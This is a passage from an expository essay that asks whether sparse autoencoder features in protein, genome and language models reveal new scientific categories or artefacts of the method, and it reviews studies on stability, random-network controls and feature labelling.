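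$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{active amino acids inside the concept}}{\text{all active amino acids}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with an active amino acid}}{\text{all domains with the concept}}$$

and combined the two as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Recall is counted by domain rather than by amino acid because features are often narrower than the annotations. One feature is active on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. It never activates elsewhere in the test proteins, so its precision is 1, but it covers only 1.1% of the amino acids in those domains. Its $F_1$ would be about 0.02 with recall counted by amino acid, but is 1 with recall counted by domain, because the feature is active in all 45 domains.

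Simon and Zou counted a feature as matched if its $F_1$ with some concept was above 0.5 on both halves of the proteins. The table gives the highest numbers they found in any one layer.

| What they compared with Swiss-Prot | Matched features | Concepts covered |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 2,548 | 143 |
| Single neurons | 46 | 15 |
| SAE features of a network with shuffled weights | 0 | 0 |

The shuffled network, used as a control, still produced hundreds of features for individual amino acids, so an SAE can find those even when the network has learned nothing. The matches to biological concepts, however, depend on what ESM-2 learned.

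A feature can match a concept without being specific to it, though. A feature that is active somewhere in every domain can reach an $F_1$ of 0.5 with a precision of only one third. Simon and Zou describe three features that all matched the same concept, a barrel-shaped structure in a family of bacterial receptors. One is nearly exclusive to those receptors, with an $F_1$ of 0.998. The other two, with scores of 0.793 and 0.611, also respond to barrels in other proteins. If the feature scoring 0.611 is active in every receptor barrel, more than half of the amino acids it activates on lie outside them. "Beta barrel" would describe this feature better than its Swiss-Prot label, which is only the nearest one available.

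### The unmatched features and a missing label

Fewer than 20% of the features across all layers could be labelled with Swiss-Prot concepts. To describe more of them, Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label a sample of 1,200 features. For each feature, they gave Claude a set of proteins, the amino acids on which the feature was active, and each protein's Swiss-Prot annotations. Claude wrote a description of the feature, then used it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72.

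Claude also had the Swiss-Prot records when it made these predictions, so the test favours features that match something already in a database. Simon and Zou left out features for which they could not find 20 strongly activating proteins. A rare pattern with no counterpart in the records would have been left out or done badly in the test.

A feature that matches no Swiss-Prot annotation may still correspond to something biologists already know. One such feature responds to the hexapeptide beta helix. Swiss-Prot does not annotate this motif, but it is a known structure that occurs in proteins with many different functions.

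The clearest success was finding a missing label in the Swiss-Prot database. Feature 939 is active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern shared by a family of enzymes. Every protein that strongly activated the feature had a Swiss-Prot label for this pattern except B2GFH1. Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif listed for that protein in InterPro, another database. Another feature pointed to a missing label for a peptidase S1 domain, which other databases also record.

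The network's features led researchers to facts that Swiss-Prot lacked and an outside source confirmed, but biologists had already recorded those facts elsewhere. In a public review of *InterPLM* on PREreview, the reviewers ask why the Nudix protein had no label. They think that simpler tools such as BLAST, which searches for proteins with similar sequences, could probably have supplied one. Running BLAST on the same protein would show whether they are right.

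Simon and Zou's third example goes further, because no database confirms it. In one protein, a feature for certain bacterial enzymes is active next to the known binding sites for a sugar-carrying molecule and for magnesium. Simon and Zou used the positions where the feature is active in related proteins to propose binding sites there, which they say still need validation. If the proposals are right, they are new facts about particular proteins, but binding sites are a category that biochemists have used for decades.

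ESM-2 may divide some known categories more finely than Swiss-Prot does. In one group, three features are active on different parts of the binding site of kinases, a large class of enzymes. Biologists already have names for those parts, but a feature might still separate kinases that behave differently in a way nobody has noticed. Simon and Zou found that the three features seem to respond to similar kinds of kinase, so there is no sign of such a distinction.

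The researchers also tested whether some features affect the model's predictions. Collagen contains a glycine at every third position, and three features follow this pattern, which was easy to check because biochemists know it well. When the researchers raised these features on one glycine in a short sequence, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Features for glycine in general affected only the position the researchers changed. This is good evidence that the model uses the periodic features.

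### One Evo 2 feature, from activation to reading

Evo 2 is a genome model from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation. It learned to predict the next letter of DNA by training on the genomes of bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. Researchers from Arc and Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 features on one layer of the model's smaller version.

Goodfire tried several layers of Evo 2 and concentrated on layer 26 because it had the most interesting biological features on first inspection (*Interpreting Evo 2*, 2025). This choice already favours familiar features, since a layer full of patterns that nobody recognised would have looked less interesting.

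To find particular features, the researchers mostly compared DNA that had a known annotation with other DNA and looked for the features whose activity differed most. This search used labels, although the SAE's training did not.

Feature 19746 concerns prophages, which are stretches of phage DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers took stretches of 100,000 DNA letters from 100 genomes, each centred on a region that the program geNomad had marked as phage. This feature showed the largest average difference in activity between the phage regions and the bacterial DNA around them. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, it was active on the annotated prophages.

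The feature was also active on a CRISPR array, where a bacterium keeps short pieces of DNA from past infections, called spacers, between copies of a repeated sequence. Spacers often come from phages, so Evo 2 might have memorised phage sequences and recognised them here. To test this, the researchers scrambled the letters of every spacer, and the feature's activity did not change. They concluded that Evo 2 associates spacers with phages and had not simply memorised the phage DNA.

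That reading is reasonable. In the experiment, the feature also responded to scrambled spacers, which contain no phage DNA, so labeling it "phage DNA" from annotations alone would have been wrong. It may respond to almost anything that follows a CRISPR repeat. Few biologists would have grouped real prophages with scrambled spacers, but the link between CRISPR and phages is textbook knowledge, so I would count the grouping as an unexpected answer at most.

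The feature was also active in some regions that geNomad had not marked, and these contained genes typical of prophages. They could be prophages that the program had missed. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, give some idea of how far to trust that explanation. (This is not the Lindsey of the rhyming study.) They tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active in the right places, and in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for chance:

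| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Feature 19746 | 0.636 |
| Classifier trained on labelled examples, using Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| geNomad | about 0.79 |

This is a respectable result for one feature out of 32,768. The Arc and Goodfire researchers had chosen the feature for its agreement with geNomad, so it was unlikely to outperform geNomad at the same task.

Lindsey and colleagues also reviewed 305 regions that at least two genome models had flagged as phage but that were not annotated as such. The flags came from trained detectors rather than the SAE feature, but the same question applies: whether unannotated matches are real phages. Only 22 of the regions were likely phages, and another 92 were possible ones. Most of the rest showed weak signs of phage or looked like other mobile DNA, which resembles prophages. An unannotated match is therefore sometimes a missing annotation, but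 more often something else.

The search for regulatory patterns in human DNA relied less on annotations. The researchers ran 1,000 promoters, the stretches of DNA just before genes, through Evo 2 and kept features that were active in at least 50 of them. They identified the pattern of DNA letters associated with each feature, ranked the patterns by how sharply defined they were, and inspected them by hand. The patterns they present closely resemble known binding sites of proteins that regulate genes. For finding unanticipated concepts, a sharply defined pattern with no known match would have been more interesting.

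Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, a public viewer for the features, has the same bias. It displays features that correspond to known genomic concepts and ranks them by how accurately they identify those concepts, so it is poorly suited to finding new ones.

### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026 with the company Prima Mente, makes the boldest claim of a new category. A biomarker is a measurement that indicates a disease. Prima Mente had trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA and on methylation, the small chemical tags that cells attach to DNA. A classifier built on Pleiades predicts Alzheimer's disease from free-floating DNA fragments in the blood.

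The data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of them with an Alzheimer's diagnosis. Patients and controls were similar in age and sex. The researchers tested their results on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA.

The researchers first trained probes on Pleiades's activations and found that the activations encode both methylation and the length of each fragment. Probes cannot show which of the two the classifier relies on, so they trained an SAE and estimated how much each feature contributed to the Alzheimer's diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had connected Alzheimer's with methylation.

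Cells wind their DNA around protein spools, and a fragment of 167 letters is typical of DNA from one spool plus its connecting piece. The mix of fragment lengths can therefore reflect how cells packed their DNA and how they died.

To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, for a total of 2,478 candidate measurements. They resampled the training data 100 times, kept the 11 measurements that their selection procedure chose in at least 90 of the samples, and fitted a simple classifier to those 11. They did the same for methylation and for estimates of which cell types the fragments came from. The scores below are again ranking scores, here for distinguishing patients from controls.

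| Measurements used | Score on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

With 25 people, the result for fragment length is compatible with either an excellent test or one barely better than chance. The intervals for length and methylation overlap substantially, so the difference between them may be due to chance. Because all the classifiers were tested on the same people, an interval for the difference itself would be more informative.

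The evidence for fragment length as a biomarker comes from the developers' own report. OPTIMA is a separate cohort, but the same team analysed it, and Goodfire says validation in larger cohorts is under way. Goodfire also has a commercial interest, since it presents the project as a customer story. The trade publication GEN reported an 89% success rate for Pleiades in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, but that figure is for the full model and does not test fragment length alone.

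Goodfire's researchers note that the SAE can show what drives the model's predictions but not whether this reflects the disease or the way the samples were collected. For example, blood that stands too long before processing can pick up longer DNA from dying white blood cells. The researchers converted each person's values to ranks to reduce such effects, but this helps only if handling affects all regions in much the same way.

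They also tested the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51, which they take as a sign that it may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that had learned a quirk of the Oxford samples would also fail on the Parkinson's data. Adding blood samples from Alzheimer's patients, processed in the same laboratory as the Parkinson's samples, would distinguish between these explanations.

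Even if the finding holds up, "novel class" needs qualifying. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths to detect tumours, and Goodfire claims that nobody had systematically applied them to Alzheimer's. The researchers had also included length among their probes before they trained the SAE, so they had considered that the model might represent it. They did not foresee its importance, however, and the finding is potentially valuable.

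It is less clear that Goodfire needed the SAE to get this result. Anyone who put the three kinds of measurement through the same selection procedure would have found that length came out ahead. Goodfire fairly describes the contribution as "hypothesis triage", meaning that the features helped the team decide what to try first. Such triage matters more when there are hundreds of kinds of measurement to choose from than when there are three.

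### New biology, artefact or noise

In all these projects, features that match known annotations are the easiest to validate but the least likely to be new. The features most likely to be new are hard to validate because, without a matching annotation, they look the same as artefacts and noise.

Checking databases is not enough to tell whether a feature with no matching entry is a real discovery, because the databases are far from complete. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* (2025), the main curated collection of short protein motifs in plants, animals and other eukaryotes had only about 350 entries, so a real motif could easily be missing from it. Known structures can be missing too, as the beta helix was from Swiss-Prot.

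A sensible first step is to check whether a feature matches known biology, using more than one source. In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) match features against more than 20 annotation sources and align protein structures around the positions where a feature is active. The alignment is more promising for finding new categories because it needs no existing labels. A feature that picks out the same arrangement of amino acids in distantly related proteins is unlikely to be noise, but if the proteins are all close relatives, it may only be detecting the family.

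Researchers need other checks to detect artefacts. Comparison with the shuffled network identifies features that an SAE would find in the data regardless of what the model had learned. Retraining the SAE shows whether a feature depends on randomness in training. Neither check would catch a confounder in the data, such as how blood samples were handled, because the network does learn it. Detecting a confounder requires data collected in a different way.

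*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) looked for features associated with a high melting temperature in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some of these features captured known stabilising factors, such as bonds between sulphur atoms. Others pointed to amino acids that nobody had characterised as stabilising, and these have to be tested by experiment. A laboratory could replace each of these amino acids and measure the melting temperature, then do the same at positions that the features don't highlight. If replacing the highlighted amino acids lowered the melting temperature more, the features would reflect something real about stability.

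That would still show only that certain positions matter, which is an unexpected answer to a question researchers already ask. To support a new category, the feature would have to predict a property shared by proteins that existing classifications separate. Researchers could pick unstudied proteins that activate the feature strongly, pair each with an equally similar protein that does not, and have a laboratory measure both without knowing which is which. Choosing what to measure may be the hardest part when nobody understands the feature.

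## Whether the categories belong to the network or to the method

A laboratory test of a protein feature does not show whether the feature belongs to the network or to the method. A second SAE trained on the same network might not contain the feature, and an SAE trained on a network with random weights might contain something similar. The feature may therefore reflect what the network learned, patterns in the inputs, or how the algorithm happens to divide up the activations. This uncertainty matters most for a claimed new category, because there is no database entry to confirm it.

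### Why data alone cannot choose the categories

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in *Knowing and Guessing* (1969) that sorting things by similarity requires a theory of which properties matter more. Two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D, illustrate the result, which he called the theorem of the ugly duckling. Each property picks out the group of birds that have it, and three birds allow eight groups: the empty group, three single birds, three pairs, and all three together. Any two of the birds belong together in exactly two of these groups, their own pair and the full group. With $n$ objects there are $2^n$ groups, and every pair shares $2^{n-2}$ of them. If every property counts equally, the duckling is therefore as similar to each swan as the swans are to each other.

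Anyone who finds the swans more alike is therefore giving some properties more weight than others. Counting only simple properties doesn't avoid this, because which properties are simple depends on the starting vocabulary. "White if and only if large" is a compound for someone who starts with "white" and "large", but someone who starts with "white" and that property has to define "large" as a compound of the two.

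A trained network supplies a weighting of this kind, since it produces similar activations for some inputs and different ones for others. An SAE adds another through its loss. The theorem leaves open which of the two weightings a category comes from, though it does not make features arbitrary.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result about networks that learn from unlabelled pictures. Researchers had hoped that such networks would learn a separate number for each basic quality, such as an object's position or the lighting. Suppose that every picture depends on two independent quantities, $z_1$ for lighting and $z_2$ for position, and that each follows the standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on 0). Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

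$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad\qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The probability density of a pair $(z_1, z_2)$ depends only on $z_1^2 + z_2^2$, and the rotation leaves this sum unchanged. So $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and standard normal, although each mixes lighting with position. The pictures alone provide no evidence about which pair is basic, no matter how many there are.

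Locatello and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond normal distributions. For any set of independent quantities with a probability density, infinitely many transformations leave the distribution unchanged while making every new quantity depend on every old one. They conclude that unsupervised methods need assumptions about both the model and the data.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks with six methods on seven sets of pictures. Their later summary, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that the choice of training objective explained only 37% of the variation in the results. The settings and the random start seemed to matter more, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good runs without labels.

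### How sparsity can settle the question

The impossibility proof does not apply to SAEs because they make stronger assumptions. Their decoder adds up directions, each scaled by its feature's activation, which rules out most of the transformations in the proof. Their training also favors solutions with few active features.

That preference doesn't help with the bell curves, because the average of $|z_1| + |z_2|$ is about 1.60 on either set of axes. Suppose instead that $z_1$ is 1 if a picture shows a dog and 0 if not, that $z_2$ is the same for bicycles, and that each is independently 1 in a tenth of the pictures. The average sum is then 0.20 on the original axes. After the rotation, every picture with a dog, a bicycle or both has a sum of 1.41, so the average is about 0.27. A sparsity penalty would therefore favour "dog" and "bicycle" over the mixtures.

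Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, state conditions under which a sparse dictionary is unique. (They also co-wrote the position paper that defends SAEs as tools for finding unknown concepts.) They assume that each activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ directions from a much longer list, and that the directions are distinct enough that the features can be recovered from the sum. They also assume that every set of $K$ features occurs together somewhere, with freely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, any other exact dictionary of the same size and sparsity contains the same directions in a different order. A smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many directions on a single input.

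They compare this to inventing a small vocabulary. A person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin one word for both. But describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalk-tree" and "no-sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" soon work better.

Real SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately and may have room for only some of the features. Peng and colleagues prove that such an SAE still recovers the most common features first if the researcher sets the sparsity correctly. The guarantee covers a feature if it is common enough compared with the combined frequency of the features that do not fit. They describe the guarantee as fairly weak, and it gives the least assurance about rare features, which experts are also the most likely to have missed.

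Training must also find the unique dictionary, if there is one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate condition in its proof that two SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree. When two runs disagree, the activations may have no unique decomposition, or they may have one that training failed to find.

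### Training the same SAE twice

To test how much SAEs differ between training runs, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. An SAE's features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that matches the features of the two SAEs one to one and maximizes their total similarity. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

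In SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, the two runs shared 42% of their features. In SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, they shared 30%. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. SAEs with more features overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. The design also mattered. Earlier studies of a different model had found over 90% overlap in smaller SAEs of the older type, which use a sparsity penalty.

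A feature that appears in only one run can still represent something real. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The other SAE had no close counterpart, so a researcher who trained only that one would have missed it. The figures therefore show that one run gives an incomplete list of features, not that 70% of Llama's features are false. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features a model "truly" uses.

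According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and others later found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small groups of dimensions that recur between runs. Within such a group, the axes seem to differ from run to run, much as with the two bell curves. If so, the region of the space belongs to the network, but the categories inside it depend on the run.

Ghosh and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 5 million and 50 million tokens and compared their features with those of an SAE trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations almost as well, but only 2% of the features closely matched at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. An SAE can therefore learn to reconstruct activations well long before its individual features stabilize.

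### Features that split and return

The categories also depend on dictionary size. A broad feature in a small SAE often splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, and absorption can keep the broad feature from activating on some tokens that fit it, as when "starts with S" is inactive on "short". If features kept splitting indefinitely as dictionaries grew, the level of detail would be entirely the researcher's choice.

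Peng and colleagues argue that it does not continue. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models, one from Google and one based on Llama. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary. They also predicted that broad features lost in medium-sized dictionaries would return in larger ones. The table gives their clearest example. It shows how often the best feature for "starts with a" in Google's model was active on inputs with each beginning.

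| Dictionary size | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active instead in most of the missing cases. Peng and colleagues explain this by the limited number of features a dictionary can hold. Suppose a dictionary has room for only two features about pets. It does best with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", which leaves no feature that is active for pets in general. With room for three, it can have "pet", "dog" and "cat".

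The effect disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features per input as the largest one. So the strange category "starts with a, but usually not ab, ap or as" came from the limit on active features. They suspect that Templeton and colleagues' SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet were also too sparse, and that the features around the Golden Gate Bridge feature are mixtures that share a San Francisco component.

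They next trained SAEs on different collections of text, such as one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched. For principal component analysis, the older method, the figure was mostly zero and never above 15%. This is good evidence that SAE features do not simply follow the choice of data, although principal components are a weak comparison because they must all be perpendicular. Applying the same test to a network with random weights would show how much of the agreement comes from the structure of language.

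About 11,000 of the 131,072 features in one of the two embedding models had a counterpart in the other with a correlation of at least 0.7, including features for tariffs, mechanical bearings and the plant genus milkvetch. Different developers built the two models, so these categories evidently belong to more than one network.

Peng and colleagues suggest that efficient sparse descriptions tend to use the same concepts regardless of who produces them, and that this may explain why people can understand SAE features. If they are right, the most stable features will often be the least novel. Their tests used embeddings of whole texts, and they leave the internal layers of language models for later work.

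### Networks that have learned nothing

Retraining an SAE cannot show whether a feature comes from the network or from the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, therefore trained SAEs on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version replaced every weight with random numbers of similar size, another did the same but kept the original token vectors, and a third used the weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of each token.

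A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE and then tried to predict from each label where the feature was active. At the largest model size, the labels for random networks scored about as well as those for the trained network, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

This result is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds, because the features differed in a way the scores did not capture. Those from random networks were mostly active on one or a few tokens, at every layer. In the trained network, features in later layers were active on more varied tokens, as abstract concepts would be. One explanation Heap and colleagues consider is that text is already sparse, since any given word is rare, and a random network preserves that sparsity. A feature for one word would then reflect the text, and an accurate label could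 not show that the network had learned it.

Other kinds of data give clearer results. When Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of the protein model ESM-2, none of the SAE features matched a biological concept. An earlier study that Heap and colleagues discuss found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. A random network is therefore a useful control, as long as researchers compare what the features respond to as well as how well labels fit them.

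### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. One version had random decoder directions that training could not change, and another had a fixed random encoder. A third, the "soft-frozen" version, could adjust its directions as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The researchers highlight these scores:

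| Test | Versions with random parts | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a known concept from few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The differences are small, so a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own concepts. But these versions are not entirely random, because they can still learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of about 0.6 with an unrelated concept, and reaching that in a space with thousands of dimensions takes a lot of learning. When the decoder is fixed, the encoder can still learn when each feature should be active.

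Their experiment with artificial data is more worrying, because they knew which directions the SAEs should have recovered. They generated activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three found almost none.

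TopK's success did not carry over to other artificial data. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, used a space of 768 dimensions with about 60 equally common directions active at once. They matched the learned directions to the true ones and averaged the cosines:

| True directions | SAE with a sparsity penalty | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
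| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Both designs did well with few directions and badly with many, and uneven frequencies made recovery harder. Choi and colleagues think this explains why earlier experiments with artificial data produced conflicting results. Nobody knows which setting is most like a real language model, so the successes and failures don't transfer directly to one.

### More consistent dictionaries

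Choi and colleagues blame part of the instability on the encoder, which estimates all the features in a single step. Their method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with a search for the few features in the current dictionary that best rebuild each activation. It then readjusts the sizes of those features without the sparsity penalty, which tends to make them too small, before updating the directions. Another penalty discourages directions that are active together from becoming near-duplicates.

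ConSDL recovered almost all the true directions in all 16 artificial settings. Across three training runs on each of two vision models and two small language models, the average cosine between matched directions was 0.84, which is 17.6% higher than the average for six kinds of SAE but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. Agreement about when features are active improved more, by 35.9% over the average and 13.3% over the best.

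Consistency between runs is useful evidence because, on the artificial data, methods that gave similar results each time had usually found the true directions. It is not proof, because a method can make the same mistake every time. When Choi and colleagues removed the penalty against duplicates, agreement between runs was slightly higher, but one dictionary contained more than 5,500 duplicates.

Two methods that each give fairly consistent results when retrained can also divide the same activations differently. On the vision model CLIP, an ordinary SAE had one broad feature for beer bottles, while ConSDL had several related features, including one for bottle necks, one for bubbles and one for beer in glasses. With a larger dictionary, ConSDL's golden retriever feature was replaced by six narrower ones, such as fur, tails and muzzles, while two other kinds of SAE kept the broad feature almost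 unchanged. All these categories fit the images, so the network does constrain the result. But the method determined how narrow the categories were, and retraining the same method would not reveal that effect.

### What happens when a feature gets a name

A language model can describe even a stable feature as a familiar concept. Researchers can score the description in several ways. In simulation, a language model uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on each token, and researchers compare the predictions with the real values. In detection, the model predicts which whole texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Heap and colleagues used fuzzing for their main results because it takes much less compute than simulation and gives similar rankings.

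Paulo and Belrose used detection, which tests how well a label predicts whether a text activates a feature, with 100 active and 100 inactive texts per feature. Suppose a feature responds to some unfamiliar quality, but the describer labels it "sarcasm". If 80 of the active texts and five of the inactive ones are sarcastic, the label correctly classifies 80 + 95 = 175 of the 200 texts, or 87.5%. Only a quarter of the labels in their study scored above 80%, so this one would rank in the top quarter. Yet the 20 active texts without sarcasm could show how a new category differs from sarcasm, or they might be noise, and the score can't distinguish the two. A researcher looking for new categories should therefore read the texts that a high-scoring label misclassifies.

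Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe an agent that revises its labels. For each label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model, and scores the label on seven measures. It then looks for the label's weakest points and proposes alternatives. One feature was first labeled as being about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that it mainly depended on informal French. For another feature, the agent could not choose between a label about code or equations and one about medical research, so it reported both.

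The French case shows what testing can add, but the overall results are less convincing. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the agent compared up to four revised labels with one original. If it always had four revised labels and ranked all five labels at random, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time. A fairer test would compare only the final revision with the original, on new texts.

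The agent could help find new categories by reporting that no label works. But it writes its test prompts from its own hypotheses, so it tests distinctions it can already describe. Another part of the system finds features for a subject the user names, and a language model then discards all but 0.2% to 4% of the candidates. This filter may well remove an unfamiliar category before anyone tries to name it. The sorting test suggested for the chess concepts would avoid this problem because it needs no label.

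### Can data produce a new category?

The philosopher of science Emanuele Ratti (2020), in *What kind of novelties can machine learning possibly generate?*, argues that what counts as new depends on the field, because scientists must judge an algorithm's output against their own field's theory. He concludes that in molecular biology and genomics, machine learning either finds more instances of knowledge that biologists have already codified or produces models that are new only in a weak sense. He still considers this valuable, because an algorithm can search the hypotheses allowed by a theory more systematically than people do and so reduce human bias.

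Ratti's account fits most of the protein and genome results well, including the missing Nudix label and the proposed binding sites. It is less conclusive for features that nobody has interpreted, because biologists can hardly compare a feature with their theory before they know what it responds to.

Small changes that people barely notice can make an image classifier misclassify a picture. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) trained new networks on pictures altered in this way, with labels that matched the alterations but looked wrong to people. The new networks classified ordinary pictures far better than chance, so the alterations contained patterns that predict what a picture shows. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, takes such results to suggest that networks may detect useful features that people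 cannot understand. He asks whether these features are proper objects for science or by-products of how networks process images. Predictive success alone doesn't settle this question, but it shows that a grouping can be useful without matching any human concept.

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, are more sceptical. They argue that current models inherit their concepts from the training data and rarely introduce new ones, which they call the vocabulary gap. As a test, they imagine a model that has had no exposure to mathematics and is shown five apples, seven chairs and three people. They believe that no current system would form the concept of number from these examples and use it again later.

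This objection is strongest for models trained on human writing, which contains the concepts people already use, and weaker for AlphaZero or a protein model, which did not learn from such writing. Sharkey and colleagues rely on such cases when they argue that a network that outperforms a science's existing tools must represent something unknown. Even then, the unknown part might be many small adjustments rather than one reusable category.

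Cao and Yang offer a way to tell the difference. A new concept $\pi$ earns its place if it shortens the solutions to a family of tasks $F$ by more than it costs to define:

$$L(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L'(f) < \sum_{f \in F} L(f)$$

Here $L(\pi)$ is the length of the definition, and $L(f)$ and $L'(f)$ are the lengths of the best available solution to task $f$ without and with the new concept. If the definition takes 30 words and ten tasks each need it, spelling it out every time takes 300 words, while defining it once and using a one-word name ten times takes 40. They also require the concept to make some tasks solvable that could not be solved before. An SAE's sparsity penalty rewards something similar to the first condition, but only for reconstructing activations. It does not measure whether a category shortens explanations for people.

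The second obstacle they describe is the verifier gap, meaning that existing standards may not show what a new concept is worth. The value of entropy, for example, became clear largely through later theories and technologies. Filters in unsupervised searches worsen this problem when they keep only the features that fit a database, a label or a familiar concern. Chess games and laboratory measurements are more open standards, because a concept can help win games or predict a measurement before anyone understands it.
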